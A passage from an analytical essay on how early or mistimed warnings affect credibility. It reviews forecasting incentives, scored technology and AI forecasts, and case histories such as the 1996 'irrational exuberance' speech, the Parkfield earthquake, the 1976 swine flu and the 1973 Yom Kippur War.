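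The calculation also ignores that listeners may judge many warners together, so that one person's false alarm reduces trust in all of them. This weakens the case for early warnings. Suppose d is 5% and ten forecasters share a reputation, each with a later warning worth 25. A forecaster who counts only the damage to her own later warning expects to lose 1.2, less than the 1.5 she gains, so she speaks up. But the ten together expect to lose about 12 from her warning. Each forecaster can therefore reasonably decide to warn, even though the group ends up worse off. Grace describes AI safety researchers who fear that one failed warning will discredit the whole movement.

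The cost-loss rule is also based only on average losses. A village that could not survive losing one flock should prepare at probabilities below the rule's threshold. Stephenson (2025) derives formulas for both the average total loss and how much it varies.

### Reputation and the stated date

Credibility is valuable, so it can change what a forecaster chooses to say. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a listener must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and useful information, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize this line of research as showing that advisers tend to build trust early and exploit it later, which destroys it. A good record on small matters is therefore incomplete evidence that an adviser will be honest about a large one.

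These models support Grace's distinction. A listener who catches a warner lying learns about the warner's motives and has good reason to discount everything else they say. But if the warner honestly gave an event a 5% chance and it didn't happen, the listener learns almost nothing about the warner's motives or skill.

Even a forecaster with no stake in the outcome may misstate a date to look well informed. Ottaviani and Sorensen (2006) showed why in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose most experts expect an event in 2040 and a forecaster's own research points to 2032. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 2036. Listeners who know the consensus and assume she is honest can work back from 2036 to 2032, and will eventually judge her by how close 2032 was to the true date.

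But she expects the event in about 2036, so she expects her research to look four years off. If she publishes 2038 instead, listeners will work back to 2036, her best guess. She therefore expects to look better informed if she states a date two years closer to the consensus, even though she does not believe it.

Listeners who understand this incentive will stop taking her date literally. In Ottaviani and Sorensen's model, forecasts then become vague. She can credibly say that her evidence points to a date earlier than 2040, but her concern for a reputation for precision prevents her from credibly saying how much earlier.

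A forecaster's incentive to repeat the consensus depends on whether listeners ever see the outcome. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, point out that if listeners never saw it, a forecaster who cared only about reputation would always repeat the consensus. Someone whose reputation depends on what people think now is in nearly the same position when forecasting an event decades away. The paper also cites research finding that financial analysts stay closer to the consensus when they forecast further ahead and when they are less experienced.

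Competition has the opposite effect. If the most accurate forecaster gets most of the attention, being right along with everyone else brings little of it. A forecaster who expects the event in 2036 may publish 2034, accepting a slightly lower chance of being right in return for more attention if she is. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, a forecaster who cares about both reputation and winning will report honestly only if the two incentives exactly cancel out.

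The evidence does not settle which incentive is usually stronger. Among the studies of financial analysts that Marinovic and colleagues review, two found exaggeration and one, of stock recommendations, found signs of herding, or staying too close to the consensus. *Biased surveys*, a 2023 analysis of professional forecasts, estimates that forecasters' honest beliefs are 30–100% less spread out than their published forecasts, which suggests that many exaggerate. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the reputation theory predicts, though some of their behavior did not fit the theory.

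Close agreement among published dates does not prove herding, because honest forecasters with little information of their own would also stay near the consensus.

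## Scored collections of technology forecasts and risk warnings

Several researchers have collected old forecasts and scored them against what happened. The most useful collections separate forecasts that got the date wrong from forecasts of events that never happened. Many collections mark both simply as wrong.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to mark the list on a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The marks were "Bingo" (1) for a remarkable prediction that had come true, "Okay" (2) for a good one, "Not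 Yet" (3) for an innovation that might still come, "Oops" (4) for a forecast that was just wrong, and "What?" (5) for one that left the expert wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

The scale has a separate rating, "Not Yet", for an innovation that may be late, but averaging the ratings hides it. If four experts say "Bingo" and four say "What?", the average is 3, the same as if all eight had said "Not Yet". The study therefore shows more reliably how many innovations had arrived by 2000 than how many were still to come.

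The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kott and Perconti (2018) note in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were less than about 50% correct. Albright's explanation was that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

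Forecasters could still extend it too cautiously. The economist John Kay (1998) looks back at the same book in *The future is not what it used to be* and argues that anyone who had projected the pace of the 1960s forward would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading of that remark but concludes that they expected at least 90 of the 100 forecasts to come true. If so, they were far too confident, and forecasts that came true late explain only part of the shortfall.

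In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions he checked had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists was also wrong about effects.

### On time, at another time, or not at all

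Analysts at The Tauri Group, an American consulting firm, recorded whether each forecast event happened and when. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would therefore succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied this rule to technology forecasts. About 38% of those looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further. Expert forecasts named the most events that eventually happened, while forecasts from numerical trends came closest on the date, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech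 Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that a later extension checked 1,055 forecasts, and those based on trends again did better than those based on opinion.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned the same team to study forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, with forecasts about population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 152 came true on time, 84 came true outside the allowed window, and 187 had not come true. The table shows these results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare.

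| Method | Forecasts | On time | At another time | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Descriptive trends | 36 | 42% | 28% | 31% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Experts | 58 | 17% | 16% | 67% |

Overall, more than twice as many failed forecasts were unrealized as mistimed. However, some unrealized forecasts could never have come true late. For example, a forecast that the world economy will grow by 3.5% a year until 2000 can't come true after 2000.

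Experts did worst here at predicting whether an event would happen, although they had done best at it in the 2013 study. But all the expert forecasts in the table come from one odd 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, so they are a poor basis for judging experts in general. For example, the report's forecasters expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942, and the markers suspected that they had misread the forecast.

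Both studies found that, among events that have happened, forecasters' dates were too early about as often as they were too late. Any of the 187 unrealized events that still happen will be late. If half of the 84 mistimed events came early, then 42 happened well before their forecast dates, while about 230 had not happened by the end of their window. Someone relying on a long-range forecast should therefore expect the event to come late or not at all much more often than early.

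The 30% rule also makes long forecasts look better by giving them wider windows. A 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success. This may be why Mullins found similar success rates, between 33% and 37%, for forecasts of 10, 11–20 and more than 20 years.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti found much better results for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements' accuracy from 0 to 1. The scientists could keep to their own fields, so four to ten of them scored each statement. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65.

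Much of the difference from Fye and colleagues' 14% probably comes from the scoring. A technology counted as present if a prototype had passed its tests, if someone was selling it, or if any country was using it even experimentally. It also counted however long before 2020 it had arrived, so forecasters could lose marks only by naming a date too soon. The markers gave partial credit, but they scored the forecasts in 2018, so forecasters lost credit for some technologies that arrived between then and 2020.

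Kott and Perconti also asked whether each forecast pointed in a promising direction. For 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%), researchers had made significant advances and were still investing in the area. Only 66 forecasts had earned at least half marks, so at least six of the 72 scored below half even though work on the technology continued.

This measure is close to what people mean by "right direction, wrong date", but it is generous, because active research shows only that people still hope for a technology, which may never arrive. The forecasts that failed in this way could still come true, but the study cannot show which of them will.

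### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

Scoring famous forecasters favors people who became famous by being right. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy tried to avoid this bias by choosing the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. He writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that they had also thought hard about the future and made many predictions about technology.

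Arb Research scored predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, giving 2 points to those that were clearly right, 1 to those that were ambiguous or near misses, and 0 to those that were clearly wrong. Among predictions that didn't score 1, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a sixth of the time. Because a score of 1 covers both ambiguous predictions and near misses, the scores don't show how many predictions came true a few years late.

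The marking was often debatable. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". The Soviet Union launched the first satellite eight years later, and one reader thought Heinlein deserved credit. Arb's marker had taken him to mean ordinary people traveling to the Moon, because the passage describes an elderly aunt who lives there. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used an AI model to mark some of Asimov's predictions by the same rule, and the model agreed with Arb's marks on seven of ten.

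Forecasters who score their own predictions tend to count near misses as correct. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is reputed to be 86% accurate. Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, explains that this figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Without those 12 it is 78%. Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions himself and found 7% accurate. Counting near misses explains very little of the gap between 86% and 7%, most of which comes from how the two scorers interpreted the predictions. The futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues scored about 67% by their own count, and that Albright's panel made him less cheerful about such figures.

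Luu also found that Kurzweil kept moving one of his dates back. In 2001 he forecast that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was giving 2029, so the predicted wait had grown from at most ten years to 13. If a forecaster is simply early, the remaining wait should get shorter.

### Forecasts about AI

For decades, people who predicted human-level AI tended to put it about a generation away. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s and found that more than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, note the same clustering "no matter at what point in time one asks". If the predicted date is always about 20 years ahead, the early predictions must have been too soon.

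Skeptics were common too. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

Forecasts of specific test scores are easier to score, and in the early 2020s they mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for several AI benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model then scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022 and 52% by mid-2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57% by mid-2022,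 and the best model scored about 68%. Progress was slower than they forecast on a test of whether models resist being fooled by deliberately altered images.

The same kind of error appeared in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran in 2022 and scored in 2025. Participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Participants also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

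*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. It found no clear overall bias, but some evidence that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications.

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, and the benchmark results support this. But the error now depends on whose forecast is scored. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than in the scenario AI 2027, which was much bolder than the forecasts of 2021. A reader therefore can't use the size or direction of past errors to correct a new forecast from someone else.

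### Warnings of disaster

Mullins's 16 documents include three well-known environmental warnings. Under the 30% rule, the successes were 2 of 3 forecasts from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems; 18 of 49 from *The Global 2000 Report*, a 1980 US government report; and 4 of 15 from the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in 1990.

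These numbers mostly measure forecasts of quantities rather than catastrophes. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) quotes a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. A grader who required the exact year would mark the forecast wrong, but it counts as correct under the 30% rule, which allows about eight years' error.

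Forecasts of catastrophe have a much worse record. In 2021 David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predictions had passed their dates, and none of those had come true. About 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty.

Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only observe such forecasts failing, because nobody would be left to record a success. Survivors would therefore find a perfect record of failure however good the forecasts were. That record still counts heavily against forecasters who were certain. If the 48 forecasts had been independent and each had a 1% chance of coming true, there would have been a 62% chance that none did. At 5% each the chance would be about 9%, and at 90% practically zero. The real forecasts overlap, so they are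 weaker evidence than 48 separate tests would be.

Some dates in these warnings are also deadlines for action. In March 2009 the future King Charles III said that the world had 100 months left to avert irreversible climate and ecological damage. The deadline passed in 2017, but he had warned that the damage would be unavoidable by then, not that it would already have happened. Because the damage could take decades to appear, conditions in 2017 could not show whether he was right.

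Regulators' warnings look much better. Critics of precautionary regulation often list cases in which governments acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner examined 88 such alleged false alarms from the literature and from interviews with specialists. They judged only four to be genuine:

- the Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease in the United States
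- the 1976 swine flu, against which the US government vaccinated tens of millions of people
- the sweetener saccharin
- the irradiation of food, as a danger to consumers

In many of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled whether it was, or no government had regulated it. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a good argument against precaution.

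Hansen and colleagues kept undecided cases off their list of false alarms, so their result may change as those cases are settled. The 88 cases had all been called false alarms already, and the study did not count warnings that nobody disputed. It therefore shows that critics' lists are unreliable, but it does not provide a false-alarm rate that a listener could apply to the next warning.

### Warnings that people acted on

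John Vanston, the chairman of a forecasting company, argues that the best forecasts often don't come true because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcomes. He therefore prefers to call a good forecast "valid" rather than "accurate".

The best-known example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so that many computers would read the year after 1999 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and replacing the faulty code, and the day passed with only minor trouble. Many people concluded that the warning was a false alarm.

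There is good evidence that part of the Y2K warning was true. Engineers could reproduce the fault by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a program fail. Some programs they missed did fail. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome.

Critics reply that countries such as Italy, which had spent much less, also had little trouble. The economist John Quiggin argued that many organizations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on old custom-made software and benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made.

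Both sides can be right, because the warnings contained two claims. Testing confirmed the first, that unrepaired programs would mishandle dates. The experience of the countries that did little counts against the second, that the failures would spread until essential services collapsed. Y2K is unusual because its date was certain, so nobody could defend the failed predictions of collapse as merely early.

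Prevention distorts any scored collection of warnings. Suppose ten warnings are all correct, and people take six of them seriously enough to stop the disasters. A marker who checks only whether each disaster happened gives the warners 40%, so more convincing warners score worse. But a warner can also claim to have prevented something that was never going to happen. The best defense against both errors is a conditional forecast, such as "if nobody repairs this program, it will fail", which engineers can test on an unrepaired copy.

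### "Off on timing"

Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political experts in the 1980s and published his main results, covering 284 experts, in 2005. After the predicted dates had passed, he asked many of the experts to explain what had happened. Those whose forecasts had failed were much more likely than the others to say that their prediction had nearly come true or that they had been wrong about the timing. For instance, someone who had predicted the breakup of Canada could maintain that it was still coming.

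Tetlock tested the experts' excuses by recalculating their scores with partial credit for forecasts they defended as almost right or merely early. The worst forecasters gained the most because they had made the most excuses, and the gap between them and the better forecasters narrowed. The gap closed only if he accepted the excuses very generously.

He also noticed that experts whose forecasts had succeeded seldom said they had nearly been wrong. If luck with timing often makes a right forecast wrong, it should also make some wrong forecasts right, and honest experts would mention both. That they seldom did suggests that many of their excuses for failed forecasts were ways to protect their beliefs rather than accurate explanations.

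Asking forecasters for probabilities over several time periods can remove the need for the excuse that they were right but early. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 of the chance that an event would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. An expert who expects delay can give a low probability for 5 years and a high one for 25, so the delay doesn't hurt their score. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders.

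### What the scores leave out

Muehlhauser studied scored collections of forecasts to find out how far ahead people can predict, and concluded in 2019 that little of value can be learned from them. Vague wording is one reason. In 1964 forecasters predicted "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people, so the size of the timing error depends on how the reader interprets the phrase.

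Collectors drop the vaguest forecasts, so the scores describe only forecasters who were willing to be specific. Collectors can also change what a forecaster said. Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into definite predictions, so some of the errors they counted were in claims nobody had made.

Few old forecasts come with probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if he claimed 50% confidence and badly if he claimed 90%. The difficulty of the forecasts is also hard to judge. Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, and attributes this to conservative predictions and to bets against other people's bad ones. Mullins compared her forecasters with random guessing, which by her calculation would succeed 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser does not find that baseline convincing.

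The collections also usually don't count events that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because they consider failing to foresee a technology as serious an error as forecasting one that never comes.

A forecast can be scored only after its date has passed. If the predicted event has not yet happened, every forecast that can be scored is wrong, and those that named later dates are left out. In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey of AI researchers and philosophers, the median estimates for AI that could do most human jobs were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Anyone who scored the field's predictions of when such AI would arrive in 2020 would have found only failures, but could not yet have scored any of these three estimates.

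## Four early warnings and how they were received

Case histories can show how people treated a warning while they waited for the event, whereas scores record only how forecasts turned out. Four well-documented cases concern stock prices, an earthquake, influenza and a war.

| Warning | Date given | What came, and when |
|---|---|---|
| US stocks are overpriced (December 1996) | Poor returns over ten years | Prices doubled by March 2000, then halved by October 2002 |
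| An earthquake of about magnitude 6 at Parkfield, California (1985) | By 1993 | It came in September 2004 |
| A swine flu pandemic (1976) | The next winter | That virus died out; another one from pigs caused a pandemic in 2009 |
| An Egyptian attack on Israel (spring 1973) | May 1973 | Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, 1973 |

### Stock prices

On December 3, 1996, the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller told the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that stocks were very expensive relative to dividends and company earnings, so the long-run outlook was poor. Two days later the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, raised the same worry in a dinner speech, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996). He asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values" but did not say when prices might fall. According to Shiller's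 *Irrational Exuberance* (2005), markets immediately fell 3.2% in Tokyo, 4% in Frankfurt and 2.3% in early trading in New York the next morning, but prices then rose for three more years.

The table follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using figures from Calculated Risk (2009), Crossing Wall Street (2010) and AdvisorAnalyst (2012).

| Date | S&P 500 | Change since the speech |
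|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 744 | |
| March 24, 2000 | 1,527 | +105% |
| October 9, 2002 | 777 | +4% |
| October 9, 2007 | 1,565 | +110% |
| March 9, 2009 | 677 | −9% |

Whether the warnings look right depends on the date used to judge them. An investor who sold stocks on the day of the speech and bought Treasury bills, which then paid about 5% a year, would have been far behind one who kept stocks in 2000, ahead in October 2002 and far behind again in 2007. The 2009 market low followed a collapse in housing loans, so the 1996 warnings deserve little credit for predicting it.

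Campbell and Shiller did put a date on their forecast. According to Project Syndicate, they expected stocks to return nothing after inflation, including dividends, over the decade to January 2006. The actual return was about 6% a year, close to the historical average.

A date was hard to give because, in Campbell and Shiller's data, the ratio of dividends to prices was a good guide to the direction of prices but almost no guide to timing. In *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (2001), they found that the ratio had crossed its average 29 times since 1872, at intervals of one to 20 years. It explained 63% of the variation in how far prices moved before the next crossing, but less than 1% of the variation in price changes over the following year. Some of that 63% comes from the method, because either prices or dividends must move for the ratio to return to its average. But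 it was nearly always prices that moved.

When they wrote this, the index was 80% higher, after inflation, than when they testified. They thought their warning was more relevant than ever, because stocks had become even more expensive relative to earnings.

Fund managers who acted on similar views suffered for being early. Tony Dye of Phillips & Drew, a British firm, began arguing in 1995 that stocks were too expensive, and by 1996 he had moved large sums into cash. By 1999 the firm ranked 66th of 67 for performance and was losing clients, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008). Phillips & Drew dismissed him in February 2000, and within weeks the markets began a fall that halved the value of the world's stocks. Dye told Coggan (2005), in *Tony Dye*, that his departure was "partly voluntary".

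Julian Robertson closed his Tiger funds on March 30, 2000, six days after the S&P 500 peaked. In his letter to investors (2000) he called the technology boom a pyramid "destined for collapse" but admitted he had no advantage in predicting when. Investors had withdrawn $7.7 billion since August 1998. Being early about technology was one cause, and Fortune (2022) reports that a losing bet on the Japanese yen in 1998 had also driven investors away.

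GMO, Jeremy Grantham's Boston firm, survived even though it lost 40% of its clients before the technology bubble burst, according to *GMO's Grantham bets against irrational markets* (2012). The clients who stayed did well over the next decade.

The early warnings had their clearest effect on Greenspan himself. After the Fed raised interest rates in 1997, the market fell 7%, recovered, and gained another 10% by mid-June, according to his memoir as quoted in the blog Poor Matthew's Almanac (2008). Greenspan concluded that "you can't tell when a market is overvalued" and that Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, had been right. Rubin had told him that such warnings would hurt his credibility, according to the R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*. By August 2002, Greenspan was arguing in *Economic volatility* that a bubble is hard to identify until it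 bursts.

So the missed timing weakened later warnings by changing the warner's mind. Whether it also weakened investors' response is less clear, because they had largely ignored him from the start.

### The Parkfield earthquake

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a tiny town on the San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey (USGS) forecast another by 1993, with 95% confidence. Their forecast was the first earthquake prediction the national evaluation council approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*. The USGS then notified the State of California.

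The narrow window depended on Bakun and Lindh's judgment that the 1934 earthquake had come about ten years early. The gaps between the six earthquakes had been 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Treating 1934 as early left a nearly regular cycle and pointed to 1988, give or take five years. Taking the five gaps at face value and assuming that they followed a bell curve would have given about a one in three chance that the window would pass without an earthquake, rather than the 5% Bakun and Lindh allowed.

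The window passed without the expected earthquake. In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near the town led the USGS to announce a 37% chance of the larger one within three days, but it did not come. A panel then reviewed the experiment and recommended keeping the instruments in place. The expected earthquake struck on September 28, 2004, inside a dense network of these instruments. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) note in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that scientists had never before had such measurements from so close to a large earthquake.

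The California Integrated Seismic Network roughly regards the forecast as right but eleven years late, and says that the "temporal element" clearly failed. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (Jackson and Kagan, 2006) argues that the 2004 earthquake also differed in character from the one predicted. For example, the fault broke in the opposite direction from 1934 and 1966. The paper also argues that the earthquake was no more than would be expected by chance.

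Simple arithmetic supports them. If earthquakes at Parkfield came at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of none in the nine years from 1985 to 1993 would be about 66%. The forecast put that chance at 5%. By the method used earlier to compare a warner with a skeptic, nine years without an earthquake cut the odds of the forecast being right, relative to the random model, by a factor of about 13.

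This case can't show a cry-wolf effect among the public, because nobody issued a warning in 2004 for residents to ignore, and the earthquake did little damage. The case discouraged seismologists from predicting narrow dates, and the USGS now publishes probabilities over decades. In 1988, a group of experts had already given the Parkfield section of the fault a better than 90% chance of such an earthquake within 30 years, and the 2004 earthquake fell well within that period.

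### Influenza and Ebola

In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus that normally infects pigs, and one of them died. Scientists thought the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country before winter, and President Gerald Ford announced the campaign in March.

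The timing claim was based on a cycle, as at Parkfield. That February the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had pointed out in *The New York Times* that flu pandemics had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. This pattern suggested that the next would come in 1979, so the Fort Dix virus seemed to be a pandemic arriving slightly early.

But the virus never spread beyond the base. Between October and December doctors and nurses vaccinated more than 40 million people, until reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, led the government to stop. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The next administration dismissed Sencer.

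The new health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. They reported in 1978 that the experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic well below one half, some as low as 2%, but officials had not passed these numbers on to the president. Officials had also treated making the vaccine and using it as a single decision, without specifying what evidence would lead them to reconsider.

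The 1976 warning was wrong about the Fort Dix virus, though it could also be read as a warning about flu pandemics in general. The next major pandemic came in 2009, 41 years after the last, and was caused by a different virus from pigs. There is little sign that the false alarm had weakened the American response by then. About a quarter of Americans took the 2009 vaccine, compared with about a fifth in 1976, and officials now decided separately whether to buy the vaccine and whether to use it.

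The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on June 11, 2009. The pandemic was real but much milder than governments had prepared for. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated about 6 million people. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, held hearings on what one of its members called a false pandemic. The critics pointed out that shortly before the declaration the WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from the description of a pandemic on its website. Laboratory-confirmed deaths numbered about 18,500. In 2012 a team led by CDC scientists estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

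Five years later the WHO was slow to act on Ebola. Guinea confirmed an outbreak in March 2014, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières soon called it unprecedented. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died. More than 11,000 died in the end. Many commentators thought the criticism of 2009 had made officials afraid of another false alarm.

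Some evidence supports this. Margaret Chan was the WHO's director-general in both years, and in spring 2014 a WHO spokesman publicly played down the outbreak. The WHO's emergency committee on MERS, another new virus, had also met several times since 2013 without declaring an emergency.

The evidence against it is more direct. In 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails and memos from June 2014 in which WHO officials weighed a declaration. The officials said they worried that declaring an emergency could look like a hostile act toward the affected countries, hurt those countries' economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO had declared an emergency over polio on May 5, 2014, while Ebola was spreading, so its officials were willing to declare at least some emergencies. Its budget for outbreaks had also been roughly halved. In 2015 an independent panel led by Barbara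 Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded that the WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture for a full emergency response.

The criticism of 2009 may still have made officials more cautious, even if nobody put it in writing. But it was at most one of several causes of the delay, and nobody has shown how much it mattered.

### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to regain the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. One source was Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli spy who was an aide to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. The defense minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war in an operation called Blue-White, which kept forces at raised readiness until August. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, and the alert cost at least $10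 million.

The warning had the right year but the wrong month. In May Dayan also told the general staff to prepare for war in the second half of the summer, an estimate that was off by only weeks. But by the end of July he was telling *Time* magazine that he expected no major war for ten years.

The quiet months probably weakened the later response, mainly by raising Zeira's standing. He had been the skeptic in May, and events had apparently proved him right, so his superiors had reason to give his judgment more weight in October. But he was right only if Blue-White had not deterred Egypt. Sadat later wrote that he had never meant to attack in May. He also wrote that when someone asked Dayan why he had not mobilized in October, Dayan replied that Sadat had made him do it twice, at a cost of $10 million each time. Dayan's reply would be direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect, but the account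 comes from Sadat, the adversary who had deceived him.

Other causes included Israeli intelligence's theory that Egypt would not fight until it had long-range bombers and missiles that could reach Israeli cities. Zeira believed this both before and after the false alarm.

He also controlled what his superiors knew. The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* describes how he refused to switch on the "special means", secret listening equipment that would have warned of an attack. Dayan and Elazar believed it was on and had picked up nothing. On October 5, five of the six senior analysts who studied Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but none of the country's leaders knew this.

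Elazar put the regular army on high alert that day and reinforced the front line (Even 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). But he did not call up the reserves, who made up most of the army.

Early on October 6, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported from London that Marwan expected war at sunset. At 8:05 a.m. Prime Minister Golda Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers to decide how many reservists to mobilize, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Elazar wanted far more reservists than Dayan did, and Meir approved a large call-up. The attack began at about 2 p.m., about four hours earlier than this last warning had predicted. People believed the warning, but the reserves needed at least a day or two to reach the front.

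### Why listeners discounted the warnings

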